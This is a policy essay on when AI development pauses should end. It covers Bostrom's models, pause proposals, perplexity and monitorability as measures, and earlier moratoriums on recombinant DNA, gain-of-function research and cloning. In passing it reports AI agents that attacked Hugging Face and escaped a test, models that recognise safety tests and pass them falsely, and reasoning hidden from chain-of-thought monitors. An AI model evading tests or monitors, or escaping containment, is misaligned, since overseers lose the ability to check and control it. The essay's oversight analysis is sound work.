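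Bostrom's model assumes that safety research makes its fastest progress just after artificial general intelligence is built. He supposes that before then, research lowers the risk by 5% or 10% a year. Once the technology exists, but before anyone deploys it widely, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. If the technology is five years away and research lowers the risk by 5% a year until then, a starting risk of 20% justifies a pause of about nine months once the technology exists, and a starting risk of 50% justifies 1.3 years.

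In the model, if people could speed up the work beforehand, it would often be best to do so to reach the productive months sooner. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But he assumed the burst of progress, and his case for a short, late pause depends largely on that assumption. The burst won't come if the hard problems need decades of theory.

A leading developer could make such a pause alone by giving up part of its lead. A company two years ahead could stop for almost two years and still be first. Bostrom likes this kind of pause because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. This gives the pause a kind of exit condition that doesn't require anyone to define "safe". But the competitor may catch up while both systems are still dangerous. Bostrom also puts the current lead at a few months at most.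 He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, the two countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

It would be hard to know when to start the pause. People could stop too early and use up their willingness to pause on models they can learn little from, or stop after the dangerous system already exists. Bostrom's pause also assumes that developers can contain the finished system while they study it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test while OpenAI was studying them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summed up Bostrom's paper by saying that a pause at the very end might make sense but would be risky. Governments would have to prepare early even for a late pause, since they can't train inspectors or negotiate a treaty in a few months.

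Bostrom also considers a pause whose length depends on safety tests. In this version the starting risk is unknown and could be anything from 1% to 99%. The authorities launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait by about two years and slightly raises the risk. Testing helps on balance in every scenario because, unlike with a fixed date, the authorities can respond to what they learn. But the model assumes that a system with an 80% risk fails 80% of its tests. If such a system recognised the tests, it could pass nearly all of them, and the authorities would then launch too early.

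### Critics and advocates on the models

A critic can use these models to argue that if a superintelligence would cure most diseases, many people who die during a pause would otherwise have lived. Advocates therefore have to show that the extra time would make AI much safer, and fear of AI isn't enough to show that. In many cases the models also favour pauses of months or a few years, often late ones, which doesn't fit well with an indefinite halt starting now.

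Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, including military projects exempt from it and a control apparatus that remains after it ends. He also explains how a pause could become permanent without anyone choosing that. Officials might put off launching a superintelligence each time the date arrived, much as someone who has decided to swim may stand at the edge of cold water thinking "not yet" every minute. A rule for when to end the pause would help only if the people in charge were willing to follow it.

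Advocates can point out that in Jones's models, with γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth doesn't justify a risk above about 7%, and many people who worry about AI put the risk much higher. The models justify large risks mainly on the assumption that AI will greatly extend life, and nobody has shown that this requires superintelligence. If narrower AI systems could find many of the same cures, people would lose much less by waiting. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing could justify a much longer delay.

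The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher on Bostrom. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, the view that developers should build more powerful AI faster, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, Häggström is closer than most people to the age at which Bostrom's model favours haste, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. Accelerationism is a fair label for the half of Bostrom's advice about reaching the technology quickly, but less so for the half about slowing down before deployment.

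Advocates can also use the stopping rule. They could name the research they expect to lower the risk, estimate how quickly it would do so, and agree to end the pause if the research stopped lowering the risk and they expected nothing better. A law would still need something more definite than an estimate of p(t). Bostrom thinks a law permitting development once a system met safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that sensible criteria could be hard to specify precisely enough.

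## Exit conditions written into pause proposals

Jungpil Hahn was right that Anthropic's June 2026 call left out what would end a pause. But most of the best-known proposals include an exit condition, usually in a sentence or two. To apply it, a government would also need to know what starts the pause, what to measure and whose judgement counts, and nearly every proposal omits at least one of these.

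### What each proposal requires

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Both conditions are necessary for ending the prohibition, but the wording doesn't oblige anyone to lift it once they are met.

The campaign group PauseAI wants a treaty under which companies could train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety can be guaranteed. The guarantee would require strong scientific consensus, and proof, that somebody has solved the alignment problem. An international agency would approve large training runs, and any such system would have to be under democratic control. PauseAI openly accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case nobody should ever train these systems and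 the pause would become a permanent ban.

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, have drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate GPT-4 took. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how they are used. The draft is far less exact about when the halt would end. Its condition is that AI development can proceed without the risks of extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse. This mostly restates the treaty's purpose, since hardly anyone would dispute that a halt should end once the danger has gone. Eli Lifland's wish to wait until "we know with high confidence" how to build dangerous AI safely likewise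 mostly restates the purpose of a pause.

Anthropic wrote a more definite condition in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company would test its models for dangerous abilities as it scaled them up. If a model reached the next level of danger before Anthropic had the safeguards for that level, the company would pause scaling or delay release until it had them. The safeguards for the level it expected next included protecting the model's weights from theft and showing that experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model could not. Anthropic had not yet written the safeguards for the level after that, but promised to do so before its models reached it.

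In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A competitor's progress could now cancel the pause even if the model had become no safer.

Within eight days in November 2026, OpenAI and Amodei made proposals that resemble the policy Anthropic had given up, but would cover the whole industry. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on a first limit to their models' capability. They would commit not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a "concrete milestone". The main measure of capability would be perplexity,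 a score for how well a model predicts text.

On 30 November OpenAI endorsed capability thresholds, based on perplexity and other evaluations, that developers could pass only after proving their safeguards were sufficient. It wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, which is how reliably people or other software can detect what a model is doing and why. It also wants limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, even if developers learn to align it perfectly, because something vastly beyond people's understanding might also be beyond their control.

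Amodei published his outline for legislation on the same day. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he wants the law to stop developers from training or deploying a model beyond set levels of capability unless its safety and security have improved to match. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that the audits could also block deployment. Amodei opposes a pause in the same essay, but his law would pause any developer whose safety work was behind until it caught up. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what would convince it.

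| Proposal | Trigger | Exit condition | Measure | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | None; starts at once | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control; strong public support | None | Scientists and the public |
| PauseAI | None; starts at once | Consensus and proof that alignment is solved; democratic control | Size and ability of models for the limit; none for alignment | An international agency |
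| Scher and colleagues | The treaty takes effect | AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks | Computation for the limit; none for the exit | The parties to the treaty |
| Lifland | None; starts at once | High confidence in how to build dangerous AI safely | None | "We" |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | A model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready | The safeguards are ready | Tests of the model and the safeguards | Anthropic |
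| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Inadequate safeguards, if Anthropic has a significant lead | Adequate safeguards, or presumably the loss of that lead | Anthropic's own risk reports | Anthropic |
| Pachocki, for OpenAI | Models reach a shared limit | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI | Perplexity and others for the limit; none yet for the milestone | Not named |
| OpenAI, 30 November | Models reach a capability threshold | Sufficient safeguards, starting with monitorability | Perplexity and others for the threshold; none yet for monitorability | Not named |
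| Amodei, 30 November | Models reach a capability threshold | Matching improvements in safety and security | Not named | Government agencies or licensed testers |

At least one American proposal has no exit condition. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Casar describes the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control". If the law used those words, a developer could claim that its superintelligence was controllable and therefore legal, and a court would have to decide what evidence would show that.

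### Requiring scientists to agree

The Statement's conditions are procedural. They specify who has to agree and let those people decide what would convince them. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a substantive condition, which specified what the company had to show. PauseAI asks for both a proof and agreement among scientists about it.

Procedural conditions can work well when the people deciding have evidence to judge. In a murder trial, twelve jurors decide whether the defendant is guilty. The law sets how sure they must be but doesn't list what evidence is enough. This works because the jurors hear witnesses and see exhibits. If they had no evidence and could only ask one another for a verdict, adding more jurors would not help.

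Scientists could end up in much the same position. Suppose a government asks a researcher whether superintelligence is safe yet, and she replies that it will be safe when most researchers say it is. If her colleagues all answer the same way, the consensus either never forms or forms for no reason. Doctors came to agree that smoking causes lung cancer because they could read studies that had followed tens of thousands of smokers, which gave each of them evidence that did not depend on what other doctors thought. Nobody has yet shown that any measurement could give researchers such evidence about whether superintelligence is safe.

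It is also unclear who counts as a scientist here. AI researchers know the most about the systems, but many of them work for the companies that want to build superintelligence. A panel that excluded them would lose much of the expertise. "Broad" presumably means less than unanimous, since otherwise a single dissenter such as Yudkowsky could keep the prohibition in place. If it means a simple majority, development could go ahead even if 49% of researchers expected a disaster.

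A survey could turn "broad consensus" into a number. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers led by Katja Grace, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Even at the low end, there was no consensus that AI was safe. A government could require, say, that 90% of researchers put the risk below 1%, but it would have to fix the wording beforehand, because a 13-point difference could decide whether the condition was met.

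Public support is easier to measure. In a poll of American adults that the Future of Life Institute released with the Statement, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Somebody would still have to decide which countries' publics count and how much support is "strong". Public support would show that people accept the change to their lives, but unlike scientific consensus, it would not be evidence that the technology was safe.

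Dean Ball, the policy analyst who answered Max Tegmark on drug licensing, criticised the Statement soon after it appeared. He thought nobody could turn it into policy. It doesn't define superintelligence, and he doubted that scientists could show that a superintelligence was safe before anyone had built one. Someone would therefore need permission to build one, probably a consortium of governments, and he thought such a monopoly would be very dangerous in itself.

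The Statement's defenders reply that thirty words can't be a draft law. They say it is meant to show that people with very different politics share an aim, and that specialists can work out the details afterwards. This is a fair defence of signing it, since voters who want cleaner rivers don't have to say how much nitrate the water may contain. But somebody has to set a nitrate limit before a regulator can enforce it, and the Statement doesn't say who would set the equivalent standard for AI.

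Ball's point about building first is harder to answer. If no evidence about a superintelligence is possible before it exists, the consensus can't form and the prohibition is permanent. But the same premise would be alarming for people who want to build one, because they would be going ahead without evidence that it was safe. Ball's argument therefore counts against the exit condition but doesn't show that lifting the prohibition would be reasonable. Evidence might also come from slightly weaker systems or from understanding how networks work inside, in which case no consortium would need to build a superintelligence first.

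### How perplexity works

A substantive condition needs a valid measure. Language models read text in fragments called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and at every point they give a probability to each possible next token. To calculate perplexity, researchers test a model on text that it didn't see in training and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose those probabilities were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for three tokens:

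1. Take the natural logarithm of each probability and drop the minus sign, which gives 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08.
2. Average them. The result, 1.39, is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss.
3. Raise e to that power. The result, 4, is the perplexity.

A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. OpenAI measures its models mainly on its own internal code, and Pachocki gives the log-perplexity of several models. The perplexities in the table are correct if he uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

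| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4: productive written reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, of a kind he can't predict |

Pachocki prefers this measure to benchmarks because benchmarks stop being useful as models improve. Most of the tests researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were too easy by the time of GPT-4, whereas perplexity kept falling. The measure would also work no matter how much of the research AI did. He thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts AI would contribute to alignment and monitoring fast enough to keep up.

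Perplexity doesn't show which abilities a model will have. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance what would appear at each score. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky making the same point. He also asks how much of the jump in mathematics came from lower perplexity, since everything else about the models was improving too. A limit of 0.70 would therefore rest on a guess that something dangerous might appear near that score. A cautious government could still choose that limit, much as engineers set speed limits on new track before they know exactly where trains would derail.

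### Pachocki's caveats

Pachocki lists four problems with perplexity as a shared measure, all of which matter for a legal limit. Developers train on different mixtures of data and test on different texts, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Differences in how models split text into tokens distort the scores further. Suppose one model treats "unsafe" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, for a loss of 2.77. Another splits it into "un" and "safe" and gives each part 1/4, for an average loss of 1.39 per token. The second model's score looks twice as good, even though both models gave the whole word the same probability.

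Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests measuring bits per byte instead. This divides the total by the length of the text rather than the number of tokens, so the two models in the example would get equal scores. Microsoft has already made one direct comparison, in which OpenAI let it use the same test data and the two companies split text in the same way. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI can't give its test data to every rival, because a developer that trained on the data would get an artificially low score. An independent body could keep a secret set of texts and run every company's models on it. It would have to choose texts that didn't favour any developer, since a model trained mostly on biology papers may do badly on OpenAI's code and still be able to help someone make a pathogen.

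Perplexity isn't a task that anyone cares about. Google DeepMind researchers warn that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Pachocki's most serious caveat is that perplexity doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied to Pachocki and published Anthropic's own scores in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that reinforcement learning doesn't affect it at all.

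IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (roughly, "Anthropic responds to OpenAI's proposal for an AI speed limit") reports figures from Kaplan's reply. The figures compare loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
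| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out nearly three years later, differed little in loss.

Kaplan warns that a limit on loss could also lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach agents to chase scores. OpenAI traced part of the Hugging Face attack to training that rewarded this sort of probing, so a limit on pretraining alone might encourage the behaviour that alarmed people in July.

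Some text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader, so loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows where the floor is. If loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70 and the floor is 0.50, the drop eliminates 23% of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.65, it eliminates 55%. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so regulators who lowered the limit in equal steps might allow a bigger jump in intelligence each time.

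Limits on computation have a similar weakness, because better methods let developers train more capable models with the same amount. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A cap at that level, which is the threshold in California's frontier AI law, would not have restricted them.

Kaplan would combine benchmarks taken after training with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors, and delays before a company uses a new model internally. This would cover more than perplexity does, though benchmarks still become less useful over time. The two approaches are fairly compatible. A law could stop training when either the loss or the capability score reached its limit, and limits of 0.89 for loss and 145 for capability would have caught both GPT-4.5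 and o3. Pachocki and OpenAI want perplexity used alongside other measures, so Kaplan's figures are a much better argument against using perplexity alone than against their proposal.

### Monitorability as the first exit condition

Even a perfect measure of capability would show only when to stop, not when to continue, because waiting doesn't make a capable model less capable. OpenAI therefore needs a second measure for deciding when to continue, and it has chosen monitorability because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

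Those monitors depend on models writing down what they are thinking. According to IT之家, Kaplan conceded that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.1 was also better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning when researchers asked it to. Kaplan still thinks developers can catch particular kinds of misconduct, such as escaping from a test environment or tampering with an evaluation, if they make the monitoring models more capable as well.

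A regulator could test a monitor by planting misconduct. Evaluators might have a model secretly copy passwords in 3,000 otherwise ordinary tasks. If the monitor caught every case, the rule of three would suggest it misses at most one in 1,000. But a model following an evaluator's script may be easier to catch than a model with its own reasons for hiding something. The evaluators would need to plant many kinds of misconduct, including some the monitor's designers had never heard of. Even then, they could not be sure they had covered the kind that mattered.

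A reliable monitor would not make a model safe. It might detect an agent leaving its test environment without stopping it, and OpenAI had signs of trouble for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Monitorability is still a sensible first condition because so much other evidence depends on it. If a monitor could reliably find hidden reasons for good behaviour, millions of tasks in which it found none would be strong evidence of safety, and advocates of a pause would have to lower their estimates of the danger.

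In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström 2026), Olle Häggström compares AI developers to people driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei's measures would hardly slow the car and that the driver must stop. The comparison suggests an exit condition that Häggström doesn't draw from it. A driver who stops for fog can set off again when she can see the road, even without a map of the whole canyon. Monitorability would let developers see a short way ahead, and they would have to pause again whenever they lost it.

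### Who decides that a condition holds

OpenAI concedes that interpreting shared standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", but does not say who would exercise it. Mowshowitz asks who would audit the mandatory risk assessments in Amodei's plan and who would decide whether they were good enough. He doubts that anyone could write the requirement in a way that a determined company couldn't game.

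For now, companies mostly judge themselves. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders saw neither the original date nor the work that must be finished, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. This is a fair criticism of the delay as a model for other companies, whatever Anthropic's motives.

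Letting companies judge themselves causes more trouble when the measure is vague. OpenAI's safety framework treats AI self-improvement as critical if AI produces a new generation of models about five times as fast as before and keeps up that pace for several months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company doesn't define a generation, gives no way to compare releases, and doesn't say how many months "several" is. Self-improvement was also the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 safety report that no outside evaluator had assessed. The essay adds that Anthropic's comparable threshold was a doubling of speed.

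In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. Whether that crosses a twofold threshold depends on the starting year and on whether well-specified tasks represent research as a whole. A company that wanted to continue could probably interpret the threshold in a way that meant it hadn't crossed it.

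The essay on OpenAI's red line proposes a more exact rule. Development would halt when an independent body found that AI could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months. Most proposals don't include both a number and an outside judge. But METR, whose measure the rule would use, said in May 2026 that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Two months is more than 300 working hours, so the rule would first need a much harder set of tasks. The rule is also only a trigger for stopping. It can't determine when to resume, because an AI that had passed the two-month mark would still be past it however long developers waited.

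### Which proposals answer the critics

The Statement and PauseAI both name an exit condition, contrary to the claim that advocates name none. Both are clearer about what would be needed than about how anyone would find out whether it had been achieved. PauseAI demands proof that alignment has been solved. This answers the testability argument, because a sound proof would oblige the group to withdraw its warning, but PauseAI doesn't specify what the proof would have to establish. The Statement answers that argument only if scientists have some way to reach their own conclusions. When critics ask how anyone would know that AI is safe, Scher and colleagues and Lifland answer only that the pause should last until people know, which largely restates the objection.

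An exit condition can stop the authorities from extending a pause indefinitely only if someone other than the people who fear being blamed for ending it can check whether the condition has been met. Anthropic's 2023 policy was probably the closest to a complete condition, with a trigger, tests and a list of safeguards. But it was too easy to escape, because Anthropic was free to rewrite it. OpenAI's and Amodei's proposals would remove that freedom if governments or rival companies enforced them, but neither has published the numbers needed to enforce them.

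A finished version might look like this, with invented figures. No developer may train a model whose loss falls below 0.70 on a secret set of texts, or whose capability score exceeds an agreed level. The ban lifts when a monitor catches all 3,000 acts of misconduct planted by a licensed body, which designs the trials and doesn't tell developers what it has planted. The body must publish its decision within 90 days, a court can review it, and passing allows training only up to the next limit. An official could apply this rule, though people could reasonably object to every number in it. It would offer almost no guidance on superintelligence, which is an unknown number of limits away. The body would also have to find a new test each time models learned to recognise the old one.

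## How earlier pauses ended

According to the practical argument, officials will keep extending any pause that begins without an exit condition. In 2023, Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the essay calling warnings of AI doom unfalsifiable, argued in detail that this danger should be taken seriously. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Some past pauses did become bans, but scientists and officials ended several others using rules written after the pause began.

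### Barnett's argument

Barnett describes three ways an AI pause could become indefinite. Governments could write an indefinite ban into law, as many have done for human cloning. They could keep extending a pause they meant to be short. Or they could leave AI development legal but regulate it so strictly that nobody can do it.

He expects governments to extend a pause by default, partly because no developer could prove that a new system isn't hiding its intentions. He also points out that chips improve during a pause, so ending it could bring a sudden jump in what AI can do. A longer pause means a bigger jump, which makes ending the pause more frightening. People with other reasons to oppose AI, such as fear for their jobs, would also help keep the pause in place.

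The possibility of a jump would give even a well-meaning official a reason to wait, but mainly if the pause had to end all at once. Authorities could instead raise the limit in small steps and examine the models at each step.

Barnett divides past moratoriums into those that people soon lifted and those that became bans. His first group includes the pauses on recombinant DNA in 1974 and gain-of-function research in 2014, and an American restriction on genetic tests in 2013. His second includes the halt to nuclear tests in 1958 and the moratoriums on cloning people and editing the genes of future children. He also cites Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 as a pause that grew. Some of these examples support his division better than others.

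### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to defer experiments that could give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

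Their letter set a loose condition for ending the pause. Researchers were to wait until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The letter didn't define "adequate", but it asked for a committee to write guidelines and for an international meeting early the next year.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They ranked experiments by how dangerous they seemed and matched each rank to a level of containment, without defining a safe experiment. They ended the seven-month moratorium by agreeing that most of the work could go ahead on these terms, though a few experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, should wait.

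In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the scheme into detailed guidelines. These set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one, and three levels of biological containment, which relied on bacteria too feeble to survive outside. A scientist copying random pieces of primate DNA needed either the second-strictest laboratory with the feeblest bacteria, or the strictest laboratory with the next feeblest. Bacteria qualified for that middle grade only if no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the foreign DNA going in conditions like those outside the laboratory. When the pause began, nobody had set that limit or produced a suitable bacterium.

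The rules were probably stricter than they needed to be. Later in the 1970s, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which rarely caught the virus. The NIH relaxed its guidelines repeatedly, and the experiments that worried Berg have caused no known outbreak.

Critics could fairly complain that the people who wrote the rules wanted to do the experiments. The organisers at Asilomar also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. But outsiders soon made their own judgement. In July 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments. It extended the moratorium once and lifted it the following February, after a board of local residents recommended allowing the work with some extra safeguards. City councillors ended the pause even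 though they had good reason to fear blame if something went wrong. The board's report probably helped, because they could cite it to justify their decision.

Homeland Security Newswire credits Asilomar with doing much to stop research from getting ahead of people's understanding of the risks. It also warns that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. In 1974 there was hardly any genetic engineering industry to object to a pause.

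### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new abilities, in some cases making it deadlier or more contagious. In 2011 two teams reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year while governments reviewed their rules. Researchers then resumed the work in countries that had decided under what conditions to allow it.

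In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu samples at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy on this research. Officials asked an existing biosecurity board and the National Academies to advise on it. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing proposals. By then the NIH had exempted 10 of the 21 projects it had halted.

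Under the framework, before the department funds a risky proposal, reviewers ask whether the likely benefits justify the risks, whether a safer experiment could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory can do the work safely. The framework has no risk threshold. A consulting firm had written more than a thousand pages on the risks, but records of laboratory accidents were so sparse that it could mostly estimate only how much riskier one experiment was than another.

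A condition that requires only a policy is easy to meet, because even a weak policy ends the pause. In the review's first five years, the department sent only a handful of projects through it and didn't publish the reviewers' names. In 2023 the government's biosecurity advisers recommended that the review cover far more research. In May 2025 an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work until officials had written another policy. The government did lift the 2014 pause, as Barnett says, but without settling when the work was safe enough.

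### Cloning and editing future children

The history of human cloning supports Barnett better, since end dates did not stop politicians from extending two temporary bans. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, in 1997, California passed a five-year moratorium on cloning people. The state made the ban permanent in 2002, shortly before it was due to expire, on the advice of a committee set up to study the question. Israel passed a five-year ban in 1998 to give people time to examine the moral, legal and scientific issues, and renewed it in 2004, 2009 and 2016.

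The United States has treated heritable genome editing, which changes genes that children will pass on, in much the same way. Since December 2015, a clause in the yearly budget law has stopped the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial that would use edited embryos to start a pregnancy. The clause expires with each budget, and Congress has kept renewing it. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, and the full committee put it back within weeks. This fits the practical argument closely, since Congress can renew the clause with little explanation, while members who try to remove it face opposition.

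This happened even though the pause had an exit condition. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington wrote that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was broad agreement in society about the particular use. The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets very similar conditions, requiring scientific consensus and strong public support.

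In 2020 an international commission made the scientific requirement more specific. It said researchers would have to show that they could reliably make the intended change in an embryo without causing others. The first uses should be for serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with little or no chance of having a healthy child genetically related to both of them. Nobody has made the requirement for agreement in society similarly specific, or named a body to decide when it has been met. A third summit, in 2023, concluded that heritable editing was still unacceptable because neither the safety standards nor the rules for using it responsibly were in place.

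It doesn't follow that the pause should have ended sooner. Editing can still damage an embryo's DNA in unintended ways, and most couples who carry a genetic disease can avoid passing it on by having their embryos screened. A pause that lasts because nobody has met a reasonable condition is working as intended. To show that it has lasted too long, a critic would need a case in which the condition was met and the authorities still refused to lift the pause.

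A lasting ban can be relaxed for a narrow purpose, as happened in Britain. British law forbids doctors to implant embryos with altered DNA, but a 2008 act let ministers make an exception, with Parliament's approval, for replacing faulty mitochondria. Mitochondria produce the cell's energy and carry a small amount of their own DNA. The fertility regulator had experts review the technique several times and consulted the public, and Parliament voted for the exception in 2015. By July 2025 doctors had reported eight births. Unlike the American budget clause, the act specified who could relax the ban and for what purpose.

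### Barnett's other examples

The halt to nuclear tests is a poor example of a pause that became a ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, after the American government had offered to stop for a year at a time. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the next month exploded the largest bomb ever tested. The United States soon resumed too. The 1963 treaty was a new agreement, and a narrower one, because it allowed underground tests. The pause ended too early because the rivals mistrusted each other, and many critics expect an AI pause to end the same way.

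Barnett himself doubts that countries could sustain a long AI pause without something like a world government, since any country that broke the pause could become extremely rich. The more tempting it is to break a pause, the less likely it is to become permanent by default, although Barnett could reply that a pause might become permanent in law and still need harsher and harsher enforcement.

Germany is a better example. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident, the German government shut its oldest reactors for three months while experts reviewed the whole fleet. The reactor safety commission found German plants better protected against floods and power cuts than Fukushima had been. An ethics commission nevertheless recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade, and parliament agreed that summer. The oldest reactors never restarted. But Germany had already passed a law to phase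 out nuclear power in 2002 and had only recently postponed the closures, so the moratorium returned the country to its earlier plan. The case still shows that a favourable technical review may not be enough to restart something the public distrusts.

Barnett's remaining nuclear example is the United States, where capacity has barely grown since 1990 although new plants are legal. Strict regulation is only one cause, along with high building costs and cheap gas. A 1976 California law would have been a better example for his argument. It bans new nuclear plants until the federal government has approved a working way to dispose of the most radioactive waste. This exit condition is clear, but it went unmet for decades, and the state can't meet it alone. Wisconsin had a similar law and repealed it in 2016 without waiting for a solution. An exit condition therefore doesn't guarantee that a pause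 will end, especially if the people who want to resume can't do the required work themselves.

His example of genetic tests shows the opposite. In November 2013 the FDA told 23andMe to stop selling its health reports until it had shown they were accurate. The agency cleared one report in 2015 and ten more in 2017. The company knew it had to persuade the FDA, knew roughly what evidence it needed, and could produce that evidence itself.

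### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

AI companies have now stopped and restarted some of their own work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on any task that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided task by task what could resume. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

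The company said it was doing smaller training runs and tests to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" with the largest run. It restarted that run on 28 August. The condition did not specify how much more evidence was needed, so almost any encouraging result would have met it.

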